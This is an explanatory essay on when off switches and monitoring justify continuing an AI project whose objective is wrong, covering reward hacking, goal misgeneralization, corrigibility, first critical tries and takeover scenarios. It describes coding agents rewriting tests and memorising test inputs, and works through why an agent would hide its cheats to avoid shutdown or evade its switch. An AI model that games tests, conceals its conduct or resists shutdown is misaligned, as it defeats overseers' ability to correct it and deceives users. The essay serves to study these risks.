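# When safety measures justify continuing an AI project whose objective is wrong

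## The question and the terms it needs

Developers give an AI system an objective, either by writing down a score for it to maximize or by training it on a signal that represents what they want. An objective is misspecified if pursuing it would lead to results the designers do not want. A team that finds or suspects such an error can stop and repair the objective, or continue and rely on a safety measure. A safety measure is anything intended to prevent, stop or limit harm from a system without first correcting its objective, such as an off switch, monitoring or human approval of each action. When does such a measure justify continuing, and does the answer depend on how the designers got the system to accept correction?

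### A coding agent with a working off switch

This report uses one invented case throughout. A laboratory trains an agent to repair software. In each round of training, the agent receives some code and a description of a fault, edits the code, and earns a reward if a suite of automated tests passes. The engineers know from the logs that the agent cheats on some tasks. It has rewritten a failing test to make it pass, and it has written code that recognises a test's sample inputs and returns the expected answers. The engineers have also built an off switch. When an overseer (the person or body that watches the system and can request shutdown) sends a shutdown request, the agent is supposed to stop work. It has stopped in all 200 trials, and the engineers would like to continue the project.

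Both tricks are drawn from real cases. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, lists them along with a subtler one, in which the agent reasons about how the grader works when it settles on a final answer. Such cheating is called reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the designers meant the signal to measure.

### Written wrongly, learned wrongly

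In the example, the designers specified the wrong objective. They wanted working software but rewarded the system for passing tests, and code can pass tests without working. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls this specification gaming, where the reward or the training data give the system an incentive that conflicts with what its designers want.

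An agent can also learn the wrong objective from a correctly written reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) retells a much-cited case in which an agent in a video game is rewarded only for collecting a coin. Throughout training, the coin lies at the end of the level. When the experimenters move the coin, the agent ignores it and runs to the end. The reward was correct, but during training, running to the end earned the same score as collecting the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) treats this as a separate problem from a badly written reward, since even a perfect reward does not prevent it.

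Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define it more exactly. In a new setting, the system keeps the capabilities it needs for the intended goal, but its behaviour fits a different goal. A "goal" here is a description that matches the behaviour, and the system need not represent it internally. They trained one agent in a small grid world where it collected apples for reward, lost reward when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps and monsters were nearly always present, so an agent that always went for shields did well. Over 200 steps, the agent destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Training on 100-step episodes removed the fault. Language models show the same pattern. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*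 (2026) describes a model that was trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A and learned to pursue the position of the answer.

Suppose the laboratory fixes its tests so that cheating is never rewarded. In every training task, "make the tests pass" now gets exactly the same reward as "make the software do what its user needs". Which goal the agent has learned will become clear when a user supplies a faulty test. One system can have both a badly written reward and a badly learned goal, as Bengio and colleagues point out, but the two faults need different repairs. Engineers can find a badly written reward by checking which actions receive it. When the goal is badly learned, the reward looks correct, and the fault shows only in situations that training left out.

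The laboratory knows that its agent tampers with tests, but it only suspects that the agent has learned something broader, such as getting a high score by any route, which would also explain the tampering. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tried to quantify this kind of suspicion. It gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with visible tests that checked features one at a time and hidden tests that combined the same features. The hidden tests added no new requirements, so any gap between the two pass rates was counted as reward hacking. Every frontier agent came close to a perfect score on the visible tests and did worse on the hidden ones. The 90th-percentile gap, near the bad end of the range, grew by about 27 percentage points with every tenfold increase in program size.

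Their reading of the gap seems a little hasty. Parts that work alone but fail together may just be badly engineered, and weaker models had larger gaps, as we would expect if bad engineering were the cause. But one agent produced a "compiler" that was really a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs, which is hard to explain as bad engineering.

Engineers can design a safety measure for a known error, such as test tampering. If they only suspect that the goal is wrong, they need a measure that works on behaviour nobody has yet described.

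### Why "fix the objective first" can mean "do not build"

The obvious advice to the laboratory is to repair the objective and then go on. The trouble is that a somewhat wrong objective is the normal case. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, the paper that set the terms for much of this subject, argued that as goals grow more complex it becomes ever less likely that programmers will specify them perfectly on the first try. Shah and colleagues call specification gaming very common and hard to avoid. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave frontier coding models hard tasks in an environment from which he had removed every trace of the solution, and nearly every model still went looking for one. (He picked tasks difficult enough to provoke this, so his result is no guide to how often it happens in everyday work.)

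*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further and says that even in the most optimistic case, developers should not expect to get an AI's goals exactly right on the first attempt. The best they can hope for is to improve the system repeatedly, keeping it close enough to right at each level of capability to avoid catastrophe. The book opposes building superintelligent AI, while Google DeepMind is trying to build very capable AI safely, so their agreement on this point is some evidence for it.

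If "fix the objective first" means "make it exactly right", the advice amounts to "do not build". It could also mean "make it right enough for the next step", which allows building to go ahead, but then somebody has to decide how much error is acceptable. That depends partly on what happens when the error becomes apparent, because a larger error is tolerable if the overseer can catch it and stop the system. Even people who want to settle the objective first therefore have to consider the safety measure.

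### The state of the measure and the step ahead

How much the laboratory can rely on its switch depends on where the engineers ran the 200 trials. They have tested the measure in the conditions of use if the trials involved the same system, doing the same kind of work with the same permissions, as the intended use. They have tested it only elsewhere if they ran the trials, for example, on an earlier version or in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). Whether those trials justify relying on the switch then depends on transfer, which means whether a result found in one system or setting holds in a stronger system or a new setting. A partial measure leaves some of the harm uncovered even when it works as designed. The switch might, for instance, halt the agent but leave running the programs that the agent has started on other machines. An untested measure is supported only by an argument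 that it will work. A measure can be in more than one of these states, since engineers may have tested a partial measure thoroughly on the part it covers.

A measure can also change state without anyone touching it, because the project has moved. "Continuing" covers several quite different steps.

| Step | What changes | What the 200 trials then amount to |
|---|---|---|
| Train the same agent further | Its behaviour, and perhaps the goal it has learned | Trials of an earlier version |
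| Build a stronger agent | The actions open to it, including ways round the switch | Trials of a different system |
| Use the agent inside the company | It works on real code, with real passwords | Trials in the conditions of use only if the sandbox closely resembled the company's systems |
| Release it | Users, tasks, the number of copies, perhaps who holds the switch | Trials under one overseer in one place |
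| Let it act without approval | No person checks an action before it takes effect | Trials of a switch that had a human check behind it |

A hypothetical case from Shah and colleagues shows why the step matters. Their coding agent is rewarded for the number of its proposed code changes that the company deploys, and it learns the goal of getting changes deployed. While programmers review its work closely, it does modest damage, writing mediocre tests and taking shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to look. Then the developers, pleased with its performance, give it more permissions and less oversight. The agent slips in a change with a security hole, which later lets it deploy code without review. Its objective was equally wrong at both stages, but it could do more harm at the second. A measure that justified continuing under close review would not, for that reason alone, have justified continuing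 once the agent had more permissions and less oversight.

### Corrigibility, and why an agent would resist correction

The laboratory's switch requires the agent's cooperation, at least once the agent can affect whether the switch works. Corrigibility is a system's disposition to accept shutdown and changes to its goals without working against them. Soares and colleagues ask four things of a corrigible agent: it tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off; it does not manipulate or deceive them; it tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report the failure; and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it builds other systems or modifies itself.

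To get something precise enough for proofs, they narrowed this to a shutdown button. They describe the agent by a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number which the agent makes as high as possible in expectation. The programmers have a first attempt at such a rule, which the paper calls U<sub>N</sub> and treats as possibly flawed. The aim is to build from it a function U that meets five desiderata:

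1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent the pressing of the button.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise bring about a press.
4. U gives it an incentive to build other agents only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U<sub>N</sub>.

Because of the fifth item, an agent that met the whole list would pursue the flawed objective as hard as it could until somebody pressed the button. The 200 trials directly tested only the first item. The agent stopped when the engineers pressed the button, but they did not find out whether it would hide cheating from the logs so that nobody had a reason to press it.

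Omohundro (2008) gave the classic example of a chess-playing robot that will resist being turned off unless its designers take special care. Nobody programs it to resist, but it can't play chess while it is off, so staying on serves its goal of playing good chess. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reports that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble understanding this reasoning.

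The same arithmetic applies to the coding agent. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the agent maximises the number of tests passed and expects 100 more passes if it stays on and none if it is shut down. The chance of a shutdown request is 10%. Hiding its cheats would cut that chance to 1% but take effort worth 2 passes. The agent expects 0.9 × 100 = 90 passes if it doesn't hide them and 0.99 × 98, or about 97, if it does, so hiding them is the better choice. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, an action that makes shutdown less likely is worth taking despite some loss to the agent whenever the agent values shutdown too little. In this example, that means valuing shutdown at less than 78 passes.

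Raising the value of shutdown can create the opposite problem. If the agent counted a shutdown as 200 passes, it would gain by provoking one, perhaps by doing visible damage. At exactly 100, it would gain nothing by provoking or avoiding a shutdown. Utility indifference tries to keep this balance as circumstances change by adjusting the payoffs so that the agent expects the same value either way.

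Changing an agent's goal raises the same difficulty. An agent that maximises U judges a switch to another function by how much U the switch would produce, which is usually little. Its judgement stays the same even if it has worked out that its programmers intended the other function all along.

Some philosophers think the default is weaker than this suggests. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asked what a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do, and found a bias towards preserving those desires but no comparable bias towards survival. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, replies that an agent's reason to avoid shutdown does not depend on any claim about random desires, because stopping early lowers the attainment of any goal that takes time to achieve. That seems right, though Clark concedes that an incentive of unknown size does not yet predict behaviour. He also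 exempts agents that are unsure what their objective should be, which under certain conditions do better to defer. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, attack the claim that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. They argue that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, and so has not failed to take the means to any goal it holds. Their objection is weaker against the claim that agents have reason to avoid shutdown, since an agent can keep its goal until it is shut down and have reason to avoid shutdown until then.

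The coding agent may have stopped 200 times because of how its designers shaped its incentives, or because it could not do anything else. Soares and colleagues note that simple programs stop when someone presses the shutdown button, and that the problem begins only when an agent has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider disabling the button or influencing the people who might press it.

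There are two opposed answers to whether the laboratory may continue. One is that nearly every objective starts out somewhat wrong, so a measure that lets people notice and correct the error makes it reasonable to continue. The other is that a wrong objective gives a capable system reason to evade the measure, so the measure cannot justify continuing and may only make a project that should stop look safe enough to continue.

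## Arguments about recoverable errors and the point of no return

The case for letting the laboratory continue has two premises and a conclusion.

1. No objective is exactly right at first.
2. If a system accepts correction, its developers can recover from errors in its objective.
3. So developers may go on working with a wrong objective, provided the system accepts correction.

Few people dispute the first premise. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) supports it with standard learning theory. Even if developers wrote the objective perfectly, the trained model would fall short of it. Its architecture may be unable to represent the best solution, its training data are only a sample of the situations it will meet, and training stops before it finds the best solution available. The total of these errors can't be negative, and in practice it is never zero. The paper's claim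 that none of the individual errors can be negative isn't quite right, since stopping early sometimes improves performance on new data. Some error is therefore certain, but it may be as small as an image classifier mislabeling one photograph in a million.

The second premise is the doubtful one. An error is recoverable if people can still notice and fix it after it appears, and a system that accepts correction helps only with the fixing. Suppose the coding agent has left a security hole in a payment program. Recovery then has three requirements, and the off switch helps with only one of them. Somebody has to find the hole before a thief does. The agent has to be willing to stop at that point, perhaps many versions after the 200 trials. And the engineers' repair has to improve the objective, when it could easily teach the agent to hide the next hole better.

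Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay on the company's alignment research blog, makes a more practical version of the argument that depends less on the system's goodwill. It argues that developers of early AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work) should give top priority to building and testing safeguards that let them change course if a model turns out to be misaligned. The essay compares these safeguards to bumpers on a bowling lane. A child bowling for the first time will almost certainly roll the ball into the gutter without them, but will hit some pins with them. Developers wouldn't need to have solved alignment first, but they would need to catch the misalignment, which may be difficult because a model, unlike a bowling ball, could learn where the safeguards are.

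### Why a near miss might be good enough

Developers also have to train the system to accept correction, and by the first premise they will get that slightly wrong too. Why should that error be recoverable?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argues that errors can be corrected if an agent tries to do whatever its overseer would currently want it to do. Such an agent needn't understand people very well to predict that someone who presses an off button wants the machine off, or that people dislike being misled. Even if it understands the overseer's preferences poorly, it can predict that the overseer would want it to understand them better, so it helps to bring that about. When it builds a successor, it builds one that serves the overseer's actual preferences rather than its own mistaken version of them. The errors should therefore shrink from one version to the next. Christiano calls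 this a broad basin of attraction, meaning that developers only have to make the first system close enough to what they intended, and the system will then help correct the remaining errors.

Christiano contrasts this with an agent that accepts correction only because it expects correction to serve long-term values that it almost shares with people. A small difference in values is then enough to make the agent and the overseer adversaries, because the agent will sometimes expect a correction to make things worse by its own values. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 conference paper, reports the same difficulty during training, where many partly learned goals give an agent reason to avoid further changes to its goal. So on Christiano's view the agent's reason for accepting correction matters, because two agents might both stop in all 200 trials even though only one of them would help the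 engineers repair its remaining flaws.

Christiano admits that the argument is informal. He also makes the large concession that corrigible reasoning, if an agent has to learn it, can fail in unfamiliar situations like anything else the agent has learned, so it can't by itself protect against such failures. Learned behavior failed in this way when the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone.

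It is also unclear what moves the agent towards the bottom of the basin. If developers could measure corrigibility perfectly, they could train away every lapse as it appeared. But they can see only behaviour, and the same behaviour can come from quite different motives.

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), likes the idea of the basin but doubts that corrigibility will emerge by itself when developers train a system to satisfy people's preferences. He would make corrigibility the system's only goal, a proposal he calls Corrigibility as Singular Target (CAST). Wilbin, summarising an interview with him, describes it as a high-risk strategy for a world that goes ahead with AI development anyway. Harms thinks it would almost certainly be wiser to hold off.

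Harms compares two near misses. If developers aim at goodness but produce a system that cares about people's comfort and not their freedom, it may build a comfortable prison and defend it against anyone who wants changes. If they aim at corrigibility and fall a little short, the system might begin to plan around its overseers, but another part of its reasoning might detect this, leave a note for the developers and shut the system down. Harms thinks the second mistake leaves more chance of repair, though he doesn't promise that this would work. He adds that corrigibility is simpler than human values, so there is less to get wrong.

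This comparison is less reassuring than it might seem, because the laboratory's agent has another goal, passing tests, with a willingness to stop added on. Harms warns against that mixture because the other goal gives the agent reasons to stay on and to remain unchanged, and the agent may lose its corrigibility as a result.

### The flaws Harms found in his own proposal

About a year after publishing the proposal, Harms reported three problems with it. The first was in the mathematics. He had tried to express corrigibility as maximising the human's power, meaning roughly how much better things go by a person's values when that person's actions express those values than when they express some other, random set. In a simplified form, the AI chooses a rule *f* to maximise

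E[ *v*( *f*(*v′*, *v*) ) − *v*( *f*(*v′*, *v′*) ) ]

Here *v* and *v′* are two sets of values drawn at random, and E is the average over such draws. The first argument of *f* is what the human really values, the second is what the human's action expresses, and the result is the outcome the AI brings about. Harms expected the first term to make the AI obedient and the second term to set a sensible zero point.

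An example with invented numbers shows what goes wrong. Two sets of values are equally likely. One gives 1 point to a red world and 0 to a blue one, and the other does the reverse. Both give −10 to a ruined world. An AI that always produces the colour the human's action expresses scores 0.5 on average, because it gains 1 − 0 = 1 when *v* and *v′* differ, which is half the time, and 1 − 1 = 0 when they match. A second AI obeys only when the action doesn't fit the human's real values, and ruins the world when it does. It gains 1 − (−10) = 11 when *v* and *v′* differ and −10 − (−10) = 0 when they match, so the formula gives it a much higher average of 5.5. But people's actions mostly do fit their values, so in practice the second AI would ruin the world.

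Dropping the second term removes this incentive, but then an AI that received an ambiguous instruction might gather power until the ambiguity was resolved. Harms discarded the formula. He had found the flaw by accident while working on a toy problem. None of the other researchers who read the proposal seem to have noticed it, though, as he says, few people had checked the mathematics. Still, the episode is a reason for caution about safety measures that rest on argument alone.

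His second objection to the basin argument was that a system may be close to corrigible, in the sense that it rarely goes badly wrong, yet need enormous changes to become fully corrigible. Perhaps no network of its kind can be fully corrigible, and the developers would have to start again with a different architecture. Small changes to a mind need not produce small changes in its corrigibility, or the other way round. If the repairs have to be large, each one might knock the system out of the basin.

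The third concerns feedback. A mechanic can adjust a grinding engine until the noise stops without fixing the fault, and would normally find this out by driving the car. With a sufficiently capable AI, the equivalent test could itself cause a catastrophe. Harms thinks developers could use a good theory of how minds work to identify other signs to watch for. He now expects that, without one, they will train away the visible signs of trouble and end up with an AI that only looks safer.

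### The first critical try

If the laboratory keeps building more capable agents, it will eventually have one that could defeat the off switch if it tried. None of the agents in its earlier trials will have been able to do this. Alignment researchers call the first use of such an agent the "first critical try", meaning the first try whose failure would prevent any further attempt.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, has made this point for years, most fully in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). (ASI is artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than people.) He argues that developers have to learn how to survive a dangerous AI by experimenting on weaker systems, because those experiments don't kill everyone when they fail. But a weak system that reasons correctly will conclude that it can't win, so it has reason to behave well whatever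 its goals are. Yudkowsky compares this to deciding whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by watching how they handle ten dollars, when that person can tell which sum is worth stealing.

Unfamiliar conditions can make testing fail even when nothing is trying to deceive the testers. NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines for eleven months, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had test chambers, experience from earlier probes and an excellent grasp of the physics, but no test on Earth reproduced eleven months of weightless flight. Yudkowsky argues that AI developers understand their systems much less well and face a much bigger change of conditions.

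Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe the same divide as "before" and "after" in their book. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, part of the book's online supplement, they say the problem doesn't depend on fast progress. Researchers might study weak systems for many years and still face many critical differences between those systems and the first one strong enough to be a point of no return. Yudkowsky and Soares don't demand perfection, and they accept that skilled designers could in principle build in some tolerance for error. But a system that acts well 95% of the time may do so for reasons that don't carry over past that point. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, from the same supplement, similarly predicts that corrigibility will very likely not survive if developers train a language model not to resist modification and then make it much smarter, because almost any goal gives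 the model a reason to resist.

### What the critics reply

Christiano has complained that Yudkowsky conflates two claims, that people must get alignment right on the first critical try and that they can learn nothing from earlier failures. Sam Marks pointed out that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to learn. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay, where both remarks appear, his defenders answer that he never denied any of this. The question is whether developers will learn enough. In *AGI Ruin*, the 2022 list that started much of this argument, Yudkowsky wrote that none of the difficulties was impossible in principle, given a century and unlimited retries. Simple, robust solutions often exist, but people tend to find them late. His example was that for decades most neural networks used a complicated mathematical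 function that worked badly in many layers, until researchers found that "take the larger of *x* and 0" did much better.

Carlsmith (2024) argues in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* that having only one attempt is not alarming in itself. Taking a sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try with respect to whether it contains deadly poison, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes get hard things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in conditions similar enough to the real ones. Having only one attempt would be alarming if failure were reasonably likely and people couldn't learn enough from practice. Carlsmith thinks this may be true of AI, for instance because systems might work against attempts to learn their motives, but it needs a separate argument.

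He also argues that a critical try would happen the first time AIs could disempower humanity if they chose to, because from then on people's safety would depend on what the AIs choose. That situation could arise in four ways.

- One agent could take over alone. Carlsmith thinks people can and should prevent this by keeping the rest of the world strong enough relative to any single system.
- Several agents could take over if they coordinated. This is harder to prevent, because the obvious way to restrain one powerful agent is to use others.
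- Many agents could seek power at about the same time without coordinating, perhaps because a war had made it easier for all of them. Cutting their lines of communication wouldn't help.
- Many agents could do so over a long period. Here people have more time to notice each case and correct it.

The laboratory's trials are relevant mainly to the first. An agent may stop when its overseer asks and still be one of thousands, under many different overseers, that all misbehave in the same month.

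Other critics say that "first try" can mean two things. It can mean that if the first general AI humanity builds is misaligned, everyone dies. This would be terrifying, but it looks false, since fairly general systems already exist and the early ones were too weak to kill everyone. It can also mean that people can't reverse the adoption of AI once it has spread, which may well be true but is equally true of electricity. The critics add that "last try" would be a better name if "first try" just means the last system built before people lose control.

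This disposes of the first reading. It doesn't touch what Yudkowsky means, which is the first attempt with a system that could win, however many weaker ones came before. Nor does gradual progress settle the matter. The German army crossed into France in 1940 one battalion after another, as Yudkowsky says, and France had no time to extend the Maginot Line, its chain of border forts, between the first and the next. (A commenter replies that the German plan was also a single attempt, and it worked.)

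If a project survives its first critical try, others follow. A commenter on the same essay notes that the risk per try then has to fall quickly. Suppose the tries are independent and the chance of disaster is 1/2 on the first, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on. The chance of surviving ten is 1/11, about 9%, and it approaches zero as the tries continue, so developers who learn something from every try may still be learning too slowly. If the risks are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of surviving ten is about 55%, and it never drops below 50% however many tries follow.

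The remaining disagreement is about how well test results carry over to situations where errors can't be recovered from, and neither side has measured this. Yudkowsky's space probes show that good tests can miss a fatal fault, but he picked missions that failed. The moon landing is an equally selective example. For the laboratory, the argument is weak while the agent works in a sandbox it can't leave. It becomes much stronger when developers move to an agent that might find a way around the switch, and Carlsmith warns that they won't necessarily know when they have taken that step.

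### Five points of no return

A point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer correct a wrong objective, or can no longer undo its harm. A project can reach one in at least five ways, and an off switch helps much more with some than with others.

The system may stop obeying shutdown requests even if it isn't resisting them. In 1982 engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to help its ageing battery, but the update overwrote the program that pointed its antenna. The lander could receive no further updates, so nobody could repair the mistake. Yudkowsky's lesson is that being able to fix errors later doesn't help when the error is in the means of fixing them. Every round of training is likewise an update that might break the laboratory's off switch. The laboratory can test the switch again after each round. It can also keep a second one that doesn't run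 through the agent's software, such as a way to cut the power to its servers, but either switch helps only if somebody uses it in time.

The harm may already be done by the time an error is discovered. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in 1954. The designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and learned of their error only when the bomb exploded with 15. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation. Similarly, a switch can't recall a password that the coding agent has already posted online. A switch does help with harm that builds up slowly, provided somebody is measuring it. The vapour in the Mars Observer built up over eleven months, but the slow pace didn't help the engineers because no sensor detected it.

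An off switch helps little once the model's weights have left the laboratory. Weights are the numbers produced by training, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model. The developer may publish them, or a thief or the system itself could copy them out. The laboratory's switch then stops only its own copies. The other copies keep any trained willingness to stop, but they obey whoever is running them, and that person can retrain them.

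People may also come to depend on the system so heavily that stopping it would do serious harm. They could still shut it down, but the harm from doing so would grow as they relied on it more. Restraining AIs with other AIs makes this worse. Carlsmith expects that defence against a superintelligent hacker, for example, may need a superintelligent defender, and then nobody can safely switch off the defender either. The usual hope is that the overseer will be vigilant, meaning that they will request shutdown whenever letting the system run would be worse than stopping it. Dependence undermines this hope because once a hospital can't function without the system, stopping it may be worse than letting it run with a known fault, and a perfectly vigilant overseer would then leave it on. Keeping a substitute ready would help, but that is a separate and expensive safety measure.

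Finally, stopping may not help if rivals are close behind. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that a party about to build superintelligence threatens the power of everyone else, whether or not it threatens humanity's survival. A laboratory that stops its own agent in such a race may lose the lead to a competitor whose agent has the same fault and a worse off switch. The laboratory's off switch would help as part of an agreement under which all the rivals stop, but an AI that each party can overrule at will would do little to guarantee that agreement. People would still have to decide to stop early enough to negotiate, whatever the agent's properties.

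### Does optimisation need a fixed limit?

Maier and colleagues also argue against relying on later correction. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They argue that if developers keep optimising a flawed measure, it will eventually stop tracking what they want. They conclude that developers must set a limit beforehand, because nobody can predict at what point this will happen.

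An invented case shows how such a break happens. The laboratory trains 1,000 candidate agents, scores each with its tests, and keeps the highest scorers. For 990 of them, the score equals the true quality of the software, which is spread evenly from 0 to 100. The other 10 have a true quality of 20, but they have found a cheat that adds 200 points to their scores.

| Agents kept | Average score | Average true quality |
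|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 52 | 50 |
| Top 500 | 78 | 74 |
| Top 130 | 104 | 88 |
| Top 50 | 122 | 82 |
| Top 20 | 160 | 60 |
| Top 10 | 220 | 20 |

Choosing by score works well at first but later does harm. The score rises all the way down the table, so the engineers can't tell from the score when the harm starts.

Maier and colleagues draw on formal results about the error, which is the score minus the true goal. In these results, the effect of further optimisation depends on whether extreme values are more common in the goal or in the error. If they are more common in the goal, further optimisation stays useful. As extreme errors become more common, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful, and in the worst case the expected value of the goal falls without bound. The proofs cover particular families of probability distributions. Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible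 default for general-purpose AI, because human preferences are complicated and the measure leaves many things unconstrained. They can't show that it applies to any actual system, since by their own account nobody can write down the true goal.

Even if they are right about that, it doesn't justify a fixed limit. The laboratory couldn't have predicted that quality would peak at around the top 130 agents, but it could have found out by having programmers inspect a few agents at each stage. (It would have to keep those inspections out of the selection, or they would become another measure for agents to cheat.) It could then have gone back to the top 130 and lost very little. The limit has to be set in advance only if the first step past the peak does something irreversible, or if the agents can fool the inspectors. Maier and colleagues do argue for this separately, claiming that capable systems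 will come to resist control, but this repeats the point-of-no-return argument, which the mathematics of Goodhart's law doesn't strengthen.

A second difficulty is that if nobody can locate the breaking point, nobody can know that a given limit lies below it. Maier and colleagues suggest ways to apply a limit, such as stopping training early or using a smaller model, but not where to set it. Their argument does support taking smaller steps and inspecting between them, because less optimisation means less chance of having passed the breaking point.

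### Systems one expects to have to restrain

The arguments so far concern whether a measure will work, but another objection applies even if it does. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, an idea associated with Yudkowsky, holds that no design for an advanced AI should put it in conflict with people. If the AI has an off switch, the designers should first ask how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only then how to guard it. Nuclear power stations have containment shells, but no operator plans for a meltdown on the assumption that the shell will hold. Measures that oppose the AI are likewise fallbacks, and if the designers ever need one, they should be astonished and look for the assumption that failed.

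An AI that searches for ways to reach a goal will, if it is clever enough, also search for ways around whatever blocks it. Designers who rely on a barrier are betting that this search will fail, and to be sure of that they would have to think of everything the AI might think of. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* gives two better options. Designers can make the AI well enough disposed that it can safely think about a subject, or they can keep it from searching within that subject at all.

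Under this principle, the laboratory's engineers may keep the logs and the switch, but they can't use them to justify running the agent. They know that the agent looks for ways to cheat. If they plan to let it look and catch it in the logs, they are running a search they hope will fail.

However, the principle doesn't require a perfect objective. An agent might have quite a wrong idea of good software and still not want to get around its overseers. The principle therefore fits the recoverability argument if the agent's goals lead it to accept correction, but conflicts with it if the agent stops only because it can't avoid stopping. Nobody yet knows how to reliably build an agent whose goals lead it to accept correction, and Arbital calls this a major open problem. Even an AI that wants its shutdown button pressed whenever people want it pressed has a reason to influence what people want.

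Applying the principle to every system would also prevent too much learning. Carlsmith mentions catching AIs attempting to take over as one way people might learn, and that requires running systems that might try. A coding agent that cheats in a sandbox does little damage, and its engineers can learn a good deal about how it cheats. The principle is much more persuasive for "sufficiently advanced" AI, the kind Arbital proposes it for, because a search that fails today may succeed when the next version runs it.

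## Thought experiments in which a safety measure makes the outcome worse

A safety measure that works as intended can still leave people worse off if it lets them take a dangerous project further than they otherwise would have. Several thought experiments describe how this could happen.

### The doomed climber

The best-known thought experiment of this kind is in *AI safety* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2025), a paper in *Philosophical Studies*. A bystander is certain that a rock climber will fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks him for chalk to help her get higher. Chalk is a safety device, but here it can't prevent the fall. The bystander should not give it to her, because it would only let her climb higher before she falls, and the fall would then kill her instead of breaking a few bones.

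To allow for some uncertainty, Cappelen and colleagues add spikes and pillows on the ground, so that a high fall might end on a pillow and a low one on a spike. On average a high fall is still worse. Their "non-deterministic" argument about AI has four premises:

1. **Certain Failure.** A safety failure will occur.
2. **Getting Worse.** The more powerful we expect the AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
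3. **Comparison.** We expect the AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide the safety measure than if we don't.
4. **Common Decency.** If we expect an action to make things go worse, we shouldn't do it.

So we shouldn't provide the measure. By "failure" they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, though they say other definitions would also work. The coding agent could tamper with tests every day without failing in this sense, and the laboratory's engineers could learn from the tampering.

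The argument doesn't apply to every safety measure. Sterilising a scalpel doesn't help anyone make a more dangerous one, and locking a door doesn't make burglars more powerful. Nor does the argument apply to the laboratory's off switch if an overseer presses it and ends the project. It does apply if the laboratory uses the switch to justify building a stronger agent, because the switch then makes the outcome worse, as the chalk does for the climber.

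### How reliable the measure would have to be

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early failure would kill 1 million people and a late one 100 million. Without the measure, the early failure is certain. With it, the early failure doesn't happen, and there is a probability *p* that no failure ever does. Otherwise the late failure follows. The measure is worth having if

100 × (1 − *p*) < 1,

which means that *p* must be above 0.99. A measure that prevented failure altogether 95% of the time would sound excellent, but it would raise the expected number of deaths from 1 million to 5 million.

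The premise that failure is certain sets *p* to zero, so no measure could pass this test. Under a weaker premise, in which the early failure had only a 20% chance of happening and nothing else could go wrong, the measure would still have to bring the chance of the late failure below 0.2%. How strict the test is depends on the ratio of the two harms. If the late failure were only twice as bad as the early one, *p* would only have to exceed 0.5.

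The calculation also assumes that the early failure ends the project. A climber with a broken leg stops climbing, but AI developers might hold an inquiry and carry on. Let *s* be the chance that they carry on and suffer the late failure anyway. The expected loss without the measure is then 1 + 100*s* million, and the measure is worth having if *p* is above 0.99 − *s*. If there is a 50% chance that developers would carry on and suffer the late failure, a measure with a 50% chance of preventing failure is worth having.

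The chalk therefore does the most harm when an early accident would have stopped the climb. Withholding it doesn't help if the climber gets just as high without it. A reader who discussed Cappelen and colleagues on LessWrong, an online forum, admitted that their criticism could apply to his own alignment methods. He added that people seem to be rushing ahead even when they know of no promising methods. If he is right, the Comparison premise is in doubt, because developers would reach dangerous levels of power with or without the safety measure.

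### Optimism

Cappelen and colleagues group the possible replies into Optimism, Mitigation and Holism. Optimists reject the premise that failure is certain. They have to claim that safety will improve faster than danger grows. Claiming only that safety measures will make disasters rarer isn't enough, because rarer disasters come later and, according to the argument, are worse.

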